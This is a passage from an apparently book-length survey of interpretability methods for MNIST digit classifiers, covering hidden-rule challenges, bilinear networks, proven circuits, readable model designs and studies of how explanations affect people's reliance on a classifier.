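$$\sum_i |x_i-c_i| \;=\; n-2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inked pixels in the 1. The sum on the right goes up by one half for each inked pixel that falls on the 1 and down by one half for each that falls outside it. The rule therefore needs only this one sum and two thresholds, with "no" between them and "yes" on either side. A linear classifier can compute the sum, but it has only one threshold, so it can't separate the middle from both ends.

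Competitors had four hints: there were two labels, the network got 95.58 percent of the test images right, the rule could be stated in one sentence, and the image of the 1 "may be helpful". They could also run the network on MNIST images, but they didn't have the secret labels.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule. They began with the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, and plotted its values for MNIST images along the two directions in which those values varied most. The points formed a V, with the "no" images at the corner and the "yes" images along the two arms. This suggested two different ways to get a "yes".

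Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then had a program generate, for each neuron, an image that raised the neuron's value as far as possible. Many of these images looked like a 1 or the negative of a 1, and the neurons that produced the two kinds of image belonged to different arms of the V. The 1 from the hint was the farthest point on one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other. After some trial and error, they found a formula that agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of images.

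A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. According to their explanation, 48 neurons detected the 1, 31 detected its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. Setting neurons to zero was a poor test because zero wasn't a neutral value for the 31, and the network answered "yes" to almost every image. The researchers instead set each neuron to the lowest value it took on any image. For images that resembled the negative, switching off the 31 neurons in this way reduced the network's performance to chance, while switching off the 48 had hardly any effect. For images that resembled the 1, the results were reversed.

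The most demanding test, causal scrubbing, replaced the values of all 200 neurons at once. Each neuron received the value it had on another image that should be interchangeable with the original if the explanation was right. For a useless neuron this could be any image, but for an active 1-detector it had to be an image about equally similar to the 1. The network kept 93 to 94 percent of its labels, so the explanation accounts for most, but not all, of what the network does.

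Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used MNIST images and Casper's hint, which was also an image, as well as the weights. Casper later regretted giving the hint, because one person found the rule by experimenting with the network's answers, without looking inside it. But he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

The same pair also studied Casper's second network, which sorted pairs of whole numbers by a more complicated rule. They explained how the network computed its answers but did not recover the rule, and argued that nobody realistically could from the network. The network seemed to fill in answers from nearby training examples instead of following an algorithm. Casper suspects that many trained networks work this way. If so, researchers who look for a neat program inside them will often not find one. An ordinary digit network may well be more like the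 second network than the first, because no one-sentence rule produced the labels on handwritten digits.

### Multiplying two sums

Another approach is to choose a type of network whose weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear networks, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums instead of passing one sum through a curve. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers.) If $w_{ai}$ and $v_{ai}$ are the two sets of weights into neuron $a$, its value is

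$$h_a=\Big(\sum_i w_{ai}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{aj}x_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of pixels. The score for digit $k$ adds up the hidden values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight $p_{ka}$, so it is also a sum over pairs:

$$z_k=\sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\,x_i x_j,\qquad q_{ij}=\tfrac12\sum_a p_{ka}\,(w_{ai}v_{aj}+w_{aj}v_{ai})$$

The numbers $q_{ij}$ form the digit's interaction matrix. If $q_{ij}$ is positive, ink in both pixels together raises the score. (The networks that Pearce and colleagues trained first pass the pixels through a linear layer, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the principle.)

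For 784 pixels, the matrix has 614,656 entries, far too many to read. However, a standard result in linear algebra says that any matrix of this kind can be rewritten as a list of patterns, called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If $e_{mi}$ is the value of pattern $m$ at pixel $i$ and $\lambda_m$ is its eigenvalue, then

$$z_k=\sum_m \lambda_m\Big(\sum_i e_{mi}\,x_i\Big)^2$$

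To get the score for a 7, a program measures how much the image overlaps with each of the 7's patterns, squares each overlap, multiplies it by that pattern's eigenvalue and adds the results. This rearranges the earlier calculation without changing the result. Each pattern can be displayed as a picture, and patterns with eigenvalues near zero hardly affect the score.

Two pixels are enough for an example. Suppose one hidden neuron multiplies the ink in the first pixel by the ink in the second, so the score is 1 only when both have ink. The interaction matrix is

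$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$. The first pattern measures the total ink, and the second measures how unevenly it is divided:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Total-ink term | Uneven-ink term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
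| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A bilinear network can also detect whether two pixels match, which no linear classifier can do. It does this with a single pattern, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with an eigenvalue of −2 and a bias of 0.5. The score is 0.5 when the pixels match and −0.5 when they differ.

Because the overlap is squared, an image can get a large value by having ink on the bright parts of a pattern or on its dark parts, but ink on both cancels out.

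The interaction matrix is also less arbitrary than the individual neurons. Reordering the hidden neurons, or doubling one of a neuron's two sets of weights while halving the other, leaves every $q_{ij}$ unchanged. If two networks of this kind give the same scores to every possible image, they have the same interaction matrices, even if their weights differ.

### Strokes, borders and Casper's rule again

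Many of these eigenvectors show recognisable parts of digits, unlike the weight pictures of ordinary digit networks. For each digit, the most important positive pattern emphasises a characteristic curve or looks like the whole digit. For 5, the first two positive patterns respond to the top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative patterns are harder to interpret, but one seems to detect an upward curve at the upper right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke.

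Pearce and colleagues also found that the patterns were consistent from run to run. The most important eigenvectors from different random starts had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. By contrast, Jenna Burrell's second run of an ordinary network produced a different set of weight pictures.

Only a few patterns matter much. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* and lost less than 1 percent in accuracy. The later paper reports a loss of 0.01 percent with a handful. Ten patterns for each of ten digits would still contain 78,400 numbers, more than three times as many as the textbook's digit network, but they are easier to read because each pattern contributes separately to the score.

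The eigenvectors can also expose overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images. When a network was trained without regularisation, its eigenvectors had large values near the border of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training inputs removed most of these values. In the earlier paper, adding noise at every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. To confirm that the border values affected the answers, Pearce and colleagues built a mask from the weights of an unregularised network. The mask changed only outer pixels that had ink in fewer than 1 percent of images, but adding it to digits caused more mistakes than adding a scrambled version of it.

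They then trained a bilinear network on Casper's secret labels. Its score for "yes" minus "no" had one large positive eigenvalue, and the others were close to zero. The corresponding pattern was bright where Casper's 1 has ink and dark around it, so an image's squared overlap with it was large if the image resembled either the 1 or its negative. The rule was visible in a single picture, and finding it required neither MNIST images nor a hint. Two minor patterns seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

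This solution is much cleaner than the first, but it does not work on the network Casper published. A bank could use it to understand an ordinary cheque reader only after retraining the reader in the new design. Casper's rule also suits bilinear networks unusually well, because a single squared overlap can represent "like this picture or like its negative".

On ordinary digits, anyone who looks at only one eigenvector can misunderstand the network. In the earlier paper, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this out. One eigenvector can also combine 1s with two different slants, one in its bright areas and the other in its dark areas. The eigenvectors of each matrix must be at right angles to one another, but there is no reason to expect this of the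 useful parts of a handwritten digit.

Depth is a bigger problem, because each second-layer pattern in a two-layer bilinear network has its own set of first-layer patterns. With 300 patterns at each step, there could be 90,000 for every digit. The method can be extended to some other activation functions, and *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) found similar MNIST patterns with one of them. But the method can't yet describe a deep digit network as a short list of pictures.

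### Giving the weights to a language model

Researchers have recently tried giving a language model all of a small network's weights and asking it what the network does. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that this works very well for one unusual type of network. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had written the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and the network was never trained. Two language models independently translated those weights into Python programs, using the weights and the rules of the game but without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

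That network began as a set of explicit rules, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. The procedure was much harder to recover from trained networks. For one trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra located the nine holes where moles appear but did not work out which action hits a mole. The holes are visible in the first layer's weights, much as the always-blank corners of MNIST images are, but the actions depend on the rest of the network.

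Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write the weights of a digit classifier without seeing any images. It designed detectors for loops, bars and strokes, followed by a layer that matched them against several forms of each digit. People expect to find these parts in a trained network. Its three classifiers averaged 49.6 percent accuracy. Simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0 percent, and a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7 percent. Astra's knowledge of digits was enough to beat guessing easily, but training must add a great deal that Astra's design leaves out.

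Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of convolutional networks with about 125,000 parameters each. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but it often identified the task by guessing a familiar dataset. It mistook networks trained on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, for MNIST networks. In another test, Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on photographs. Claude still worked out which outputs belonged together, but it gave the wrong names to every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it had remembered the usual order. Most of these tests were run only once, but they show that correctly guessing what a network was trained on isn't good evidence of having followed its computation.

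### Circuits with a proof

For ordinary digit networks, researchers often settle for finding a circuit, a part of the network that can produce nearly the same output on its own. A program removes neurons one at a time by fixing their values, for example at zero, and checks whether the output stays close to the original. It usually checks only a sample of images, so the circuit may fail on images almost identical to those in the sample.

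Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a proof instead of testing a circuit on a sample of images. They joined a network to a copy of its circuit and used a verifier to check how far apart their logits could get. One guarantee is that the circuit's logits stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's for every image within a set distance of the chosen ones. Another is that the circuit's logits stay within the tolerance even when the removed neurons take any values the network could produce for images in that region.

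| What the check covers | Method | Average neurons in MNIST circuit | Circuits that passed the full check | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the image | Sampled images | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s |
| Changes to the image | Proof | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| Values of removed neurons | Set to zero | 20.0 | 58.0% | 0.1 s |
| Values of removed neurons | Set to their average | 19.2 | 55.7% | Under 0.1 s |
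| Values of removed neurons | Proof | 17.0 | 100% | 715 s |

The proven circuits are about as small as the others but far more reliable. However, each one took more than ten minutes to find, even in a small network, and its guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the images used to find it. The proof also shows only that these 16 or so neurons are enough to reproduce the logits, not what any of them detects.

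### Reasons in LeNet

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat each neuron as a reason for or against statements such as "this image shows a 3". They trained a LeNet network to more than 99 percent accuracy and recorded every neuron's value on 1,024 test images.

To measure a neuron's strength as a reason, a program starts by giving every image the same probability. It multiplies each image's probability by $e$ to the power of the neuron's value on that image, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength is then

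$$D=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\text{odds of a 3 afterwards}}{\text{odds of a 3 beforehand}}$$

Suppose two of four images are 3s, and the neuron has a value of 2 on the 3s and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 go from 1 to 7.39, so the strength is 1. If the strength were negative, the neuron would be a reason against a 3. The same neuron can also be a reason for several digits.

In LeNet, the strengths were small in the early layers and larger in the later ones. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested them by changing 20 neurons at a time in a late hidden layer. For images of a given digit, they chose the neurons that were the strongest reasons against that digit and pushed their values far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Making the network output one particular wrong digit was harder and worked about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

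These interventions show that the neurons can change the answer, but the interventions may push neurons to values that no real digit would produce. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave theoretical guarantees that the strengths reflect the network's mechanism to future work. The method works from the neurons' values, not directly from the weights. It relates each neuron to a label without identifying the ink that activates it. A neuron could be a strong reason for a 3 because it detects a curve or the gap on the left.

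### Many explanations for one network

Even a complete explanation that passes every test might not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to decide whether two on-or-off inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations per circuit in terms of logical steps.

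The interpretations can describe different procedures. One way to find out whether two inputs differ is to check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, then accept either case. Both methods give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, and a neuron's values may fit more than one of those steps.

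Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as networks got larger, though fewer when a network had to learn several tasks at once. They also trained a network to tell MNIST 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. These counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ, because adding a useless neuron to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. But removing useless neurons doesn't always leave just one circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network has to output its second input. Two circuits can do this, and neither works if any part is removed. One copies the second input. The other takes the first input and reverses it whenever the two differ, which always gives the second.

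The eigenvectors of a bilinear network have the same problem. In the two-pixel example, the score can be written exactly as either the product of the two pixels or a total-ink term minus an uneven-ink term. The interaction matrix is unique, but it does not determine which description a person should call the network's procedure.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar evidence from language models. Yavuz changed the values of groups of 12 neurons to make small models give wrong answers to two-step questions, such as one about the villain of *The Lion King*, and then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had originally had only a small lead over the wrong one, but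 in only 4 of the 13 where the lead had been larger. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory because the cutoff between small and large leads was chosen after some of the results were in. If digit networks behave similarly, a network's answer for a clear 7 might have fewer competing explanations than its answer for a smudged one.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to stop a network from misreading barred 7s may be satisfied with any explanation that identifies a repair. This reply is less convincing when the rival circuits behave differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how researchers search for circuits and found that the resulting circuits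 were not functionally interchangeable.

Researchers can also demand more from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's final test partly did this for Casper's network by also replacing the values of the 121 neurons they considered useless. That ruled out explanations in which those neurons matter, but not every rival explanation of the other 79.

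Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest a way to test whether two networks follow the same procedure without first identifying it. Their method makes many variants of each network by changing parts that seem not to matter, then compares the variants' hidden values. They tried it on 600 language-model-style networks that used six known procedures to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same procedure matched closely, while those that sorted the list hardly matched those that counted duplicates, with an average score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method still depends on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter, which is itself a search for a circuit. It could help show whether Burrell's two digit-recognition networks follow the same procedure despite their different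 weight pictures.

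## Can a digit classifier be built so that people can read it?

Most of the methods described so far try to explain a finished network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that for important decisions, people should instead use a model they can read from the start, so that its calculation is the explanation.

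### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. It can't be completely faithful, because then it would equal the original and nobody would need the original. If it matches the black box in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the black box in the other 10 percent.

Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same evidence. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data that Rudin studied, so a second model that used race could imitate the first one well. Someone who relied on the second model to explain the first would then wrongly conclude that the first used race.

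Part of this argument depends on what counts as readable. The patterns that researchers extract from a bilinear network reproduce its scores exactly and are easier to read than its weights. Rudin would say that the network was already readable before anyone extracted them.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables in which each column has a clear meaning. For example, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. A single pixel means much less than a person's age, and for images Rudin claims only that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy.

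She is optimistic because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If this group is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. For digits, whether it does depends on how much accuracy someone will give up. A linear classifier, with its ten templates, belongs to the group if 92 percent accuracy is good enough, but not if the standard is 99 percent.

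*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions, but lists handwriting recognition as low-stakes. Researchers can therefore use MNIST to test whether readable image classifiers are possible, but not whether courts and hospitals should require them.

### Looking up similar digits

The nearest-neighbour method needs no training. A program stores the 60,000 training images and measures the squared distance from a new image $x$ to each stored image $s$:

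$$\sum_{i=1}^{784}(x_i-s_i)^2$$

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new image with its stored images, finds the closest few, often three, and gives the most common label among them. Those few images are the explanation, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The stored images contain about 47 million numbers, nearly 2,000 times as many as the textbook's digit network, but each number is the amount of ink in one pixel.

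In the 1998 paper on LeNet-5, this method misread 5.0 percent of the MNIST test digits, or 2.4 percent when a program first straightened the slanted ones. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) reports 91 to 92 percent accuracy for a related method, and 96 to 97 percent after some hand tuning.

The method's weakness is how it measures the distance between images. If an upright stroke is 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving it one pixel sideways gives an image at a squared distance of 40 from the original. A blank image is at a squared distance of only 20, so the stroke counts as closer to a blank image than to its own shifted copy. The effect is milder in MNIST, where strokes are thicker. A more accurate method needs a better measure of distance, which a network can learn.

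### Following a 6 through a prototype network

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that compares each image with 15 learned examples, called prototypes. An encoder with four convolutional layers compresses the image's 784 pixels into a code of 40 numbers, and each prototype is a code of the same length. A decoder learns to redraw images from their codes, so it can also turn the prototypes into pictures, most of which look like sharp handwritten digits.

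The training loss adds three terms to the cross-entropy. One penalises poor redrawing, one pulls each prototype towards the code of a training image, and one pulls each training image's code towards a prototype. When the researchers trained a similar network on pictures of cars without the term that pulls prototypes towards training images, the prototypes no longer looked like real pictures.

To classify an image with code $c$, the network measures its squared distance to each prototype $p_j$ and combines the 15 distances into a logit for each digit $k$:

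$$z_k=\sum_{j=1}^{15} w_{kj}\,\lVert c-p_j\rVert^2$$

Li and colleagues follow one handwritten 6 through these steps. Three of the prototypes look like 6s, with different loops and slants, and the image was closer to these three than to any others. It was much closer to one of them than to the other two. The weighted sums and the softmax then gave 6 a probability of 99.99 percent.

The weights work mainly by elimination. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 to the digit 0, so a hypothetical squared distance of 1.5 between an image and this prototype would lower the logit for 0 by 38.5. The prototype closest to the handwritten 6 appears to have a weight of −11.20 to the digit 6, so a hypothetical squared distance of 0.2 would lower the logit for 6 by only 2.2. The explanation "It is a 6 because it looks like this 6" therefore leaves out much of the calculation, which also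 depends on how little the image looks like a 0, a 4 or a 7.

One prototype looks like a 2, but its strongest negative weights are to 7 and 8. Li and colleagues point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail, and like an 8 if a line joined two of its ends. This explanation is plausible, but it is the kind of after-the-fact interpretation they wanted to avoid.

The network was 99.22 percent accurate on MNIST, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity, a difference of one image in 10,000. On the cars, the difference was also one image, out of 154.

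The prototypes and their weights contain only 750 numbers, but the encoder has about 21,700, nearly as many as the whole textbook network. The encoder's filters are no easier to read than those of any other convolutional network.

### When similar codes don't mean similar pictures

The pictures of prototypes help a viewer only if images with similar codes also look similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that they do not always. It tested ProtoPNet, a later design from *This Looks Like That* (2018) that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. For example, ProtoPNet might match a bird's head to the head of a sparrow in a training photograph.

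In one experiment, researchers changed pixels in bird images by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The birds looked the same to people and the network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach. For one network, the researchers could move at least one of the five strongest matches this way on 99.5 percent of the images tested.

In another, they compressed the training photographs of half the species with JPEG, which leaves faint traces in a picture. The same type of network was 80.2 percent accurate when the test photographs were compressed in the same pattern, but only 44.8 percent accurate on the original photographs. The compression clearly mattered a great deal, yet the explanations showed only matching parts of birds. As with a heat map of Colored MNIST, a viewer could see where the evidence was but not which property of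 it the network used.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not test digits. In Li and colleagues' network, the code has to contain enough information to redraw the digit. This probably limits the problem, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the encoder is still a convolutional network, and small changes to the pixels can mislead such networks on MNIST too.

The similarities to prototypes are real steps in the network's calculation, unlike the scores in many heat maps, and Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototypes are often useful. But the network calculates these similarities from codes rather than from the pictures that the viewer compares.

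The repairs have had mixed results. Adversarial training reduced the first attack's success rate from 99.5 to 34.0 percent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent. Randomly compressing training photographs of every species worked better against the second problem. Accuracy on the original photographs rose to 76.3 percent and the similarity scores became steadier, but someone has to suspect compression before they can use this repair.

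ProtoPNet displays a fixed number of its strongest matches, which may not be enough to determine its answer (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, 2025). In their example, the network classifies an image as a royal penguin and displays a strong match to a royal penguin's beak. Another image could match that beak equally well but be classified as an emperor penguin because of several slightly weaker matches.

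One method adds prototypes to an explanation until their similarity scores guarantee the classifier's answer. On MNIST, explanations for a network with 98 percent accuracy needed 8.8 prototypes on average, compared with 41.4 for CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers only the step from similarity scores to the answer, so a person still can't tell what in the pixels produced the scores.

A newer network, described in Kim and Ha's *Engram Memory Network* (2026), stores 2,000 real training images and shows the viewer the three that respond most strongly. It is 99.19 percent accurate on MNIST, and four other prototype networks scored between 99.05 and about 99.4 percent, but Kim and Ha did not compare it with an ordinary network. They used automatic measures, not people, to judge whether the displayed digits resembled the input. One of these measures compares images using values from inside another neural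 network, so it also depends on a learned distance. Some prototypes are hard to interpret even when a person can see them. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) reports that one of its prototypes for 5 was a patch of blank pixels.

### A tree of pixel filters

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a decision tree that has no hidden codes. Each branching point, or node, works like a hidden neuron with an S-shaped curve. It has a filter with one weight for each pixel, and its output is the probability of taking the right-hand branch.

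Each path ends at a leaf, which stores fixed probabilities for the ten digits. The tree makes its prediction from the leaf the image is most likely to reach. The tree has 255 filters across eight levels of decisions, but only eight are on the path to any one leaf. Those eight filters and the direction taken at each explain the prediction.

Some of the filters are easy to understand. In a smaller tree with four levels, one node handles only 3s and 8s. Its filter responds to ink in the two gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8, so a person can see that blank paper there counts as evidence for a 3. Filters near the top are likely to be harder to name, because they have to divide many digits into two groups. Frosst and Hinton also used a penalty that encourages each node to send about half of its images each way, whether or not the images in each half have anything obvious in common.

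The eight-level tree reached at most 94.45 percent accuracy when trained on the labels. Few examples reach its lower nodes. The 128 nodes in the last row of decisions share 60,000 images, or about 470 each, and each node has 785 numbers to learn. Frosst and Hinton therefore trained another tree on a mixture of the labels and a convolutional network's probabilities, which can show, for example, that a particular 4 is nearly a 9.

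This raised accuracy to 96.76 percent, or 324 mistakes on the test set, compared with 99.21 percent, or 79 mistakes, for the convolutional network. Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply here, because the tree replaces the network instead of explaining it, and the path accurately shows how the tree reached its answer.

### Weights that look like digits

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, kept the linear classifier's 784 weights per digit but changed how it turns them into probabilities. Their classifier measures the distance $d_k$ between the image and the weights for digit $k$, then computes

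$$d_k=\lVert x-w_k\rVert,\qquad p_k=\frac{d_k^{-n}}{\sum_j d_j^{-n}}$$

where $n$ is a number that the designer chooses. With $n=10$ and only two digits, distances of 6 and 7 give the closer digit a probability of 82 percent. The loss is still $-\ln p_t$ for the correct digit $t$.

With harmonic loss, the probability of the correct digit approaches 1 as the distance between the image and that digit's weights approaches 0, whereas ordinary softmax requires the gap between logits to keep growing. Training therefore pulls each set of weights towards the images of its digit. The trained weights look like digits, and most of those near the border are almost exactly zero. The layer's accuracy was 92.49 percent, compared with 92.50 percent for the same single layer trained with cross-entropy.

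A little algebra explains why the two are so close:

$$\lVert x-w_k\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\Big(\sum_i w_{ki}x_i-\tfrac12\lVert w_k\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term is the same for every digit, so the smallest distance belongs to the digit with the largest value in the brackets. That value is the logit of a linear classifier whose bias is $-\tfrac12\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. The harmonic classifier is therefore still a set of ten templates and, like other linear classifiers, can't perfectly separate pairs such as 4 and 9 on the training set.

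Baek and colleagues did not try a deeper digit network. With hidden layers, the distances would be between lists of hidden values, and the weights would no longer be pictures. In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) trained deeper networks on MNIST and other image sets, using several kinds of distance. But they judged readability by how much of the variation in the last hidden layer lies along a few directions, and a layer can score well on this measure without anyone knowing what it detects.

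In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) tried to make the comparison closer to how people judge similarity, using a theory from psychology in which similarity increases with the features two things share and decreases with those only one has. When they replaced the last layer of a large pretrained network with one based on this theory, accuracy on MNIST was 99.3 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for the usual layer. In a separate experiment, they stored prototypes as images and found them much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary layer. But the features are still learned directions in a hidden space, so a viewer may not know which ones two digits share.

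Logical rules can refer directly to pixels. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) colors pixels red where its rules require ink and blue where they require a blank. The picture shows where ink must be absent, which many heat maps don't. But a pixel's brightness shows only how often it appears in the rules, so the picture doesn't show which pixel conditions must hold together.

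### The price of a readable digit classifier

| Design | MNIST accuracy | Ordinary network for comparison | What remains hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 95.0% | 99.05% (LeNet-5) | Little, but pixel distance is a poor match for human judgement |
| Prototype network | 99.22% | 99.23% | The encoder |
| Soft decision tree | 96.76% | 99.21% | Probably the filters near the top |
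| Harmonic loss, one layer | 92.49% | 92.50% (one layer) | Little |

Harmonic loss made the weights more readable than those of a linear classifier, with almost no drop in accuracy, but people could already partly read the linear classifier's templates. Nearest neighbours and the soft tree keep the whole calculation close to the pixels, but they make four or five times as many mistakes as the convolutional networks they were compared with. The prototype network avoids these extra mistakes by doing most of its calculation in an encoder that nobody can read.

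For digits, Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore holds for the last step of the calculation, from similarities to an answer. None of these four designs both reaches 99 percent accuracy and lets a person follow the steps from the pixels to those similarities. Such a classifier may still exist, and Rudin expects readable models to be harder to find than black boxes.

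## Do explanations help people trust a digit classifier when they should?

Someone who can follow a classifier's calculation may still accept its wrong answers. Researchers can find out whether an explanation helps only by showing it to people and checking whether they accept the classifier's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Many experiments measure something easier, such as how much people say they trust the system.

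### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how they use its output, for example how often they accept its answers. Reliance is appropriate if people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

Suppose a classifier reads 100 digits on cheques and gets 90 right. Two bank clerks check its work, and each accepts 90 answers. One rejects exactly the 10 wrong answers, while the other rejects 10 right answers and accepts all the wrong ones. Both clerks rely on the classifier equally often and might rate it the same on a questionnaire, but only the first catches any mistakes. An explanation helps a clerk check answers only if it makes the clerk's decisions depend more on whether each answer is right.

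Trust can even fall when decisions improve. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose investments with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were also told why each factor mattered to an investment made fewer risky choices, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported less trust in it. A researcher who measured only trust might have concluded that the extra information did harm.

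Researchers measure trust far more often than reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and two that measured reliance.

### Rating a network's answers on MNIST

In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), Ford, Kenny and Keane report two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants saw MNIST digits with labels assigned by a convolutional network, and rated how correct each label was on a five-point scale. Some participants also saw three similar images from the training set as an explanation.

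A second program picked these images. It works like a nearest-neighbour classifier, but compares images by the features that mattered to the network. The explanation is, in effect, "the network called this a 9 because it resembles these". If the network had misread a 4 as a 9, the three images might be 9s with narrow, angular loops.

The researchers also varied how many of the labels were wrong. The ratings below are averages for the wrong labels, and a higher rating means that people thought the label more correct:

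| Experiment | Participants | Share of labels that were wrong | Rating without explanations | Rating with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 165 | 3, 30 or 60% | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Second | 184 | 4, 12, 20 or 28% | 1.24 | 1.40 |

The explanations made mistakes look slightly more correct. The differences of 0.20 and 0.16 are 5 and 4 percent of the scale's range, and on average people still firmly rejected the wrong labels. But explanations meant to help people catch errors should make mistakes look less correct.

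The participants may not have been fooled. Three 9s that look like the misread 4 are evidence that it was easy to misread, and someone might reasonably rate an understandable mistake less harshly. The scale doesn't distinguish people who excused the mistake from people who began to think the network was right.

The explanations had no effect on reported trust or satisfaction. But once more than about 4 percent of the labels were wrong, people trusted the network less and judged it less correct and less reasonable. Their trust therefore followed its accuracy, which they had learned about by seeing the mistakes themselves.

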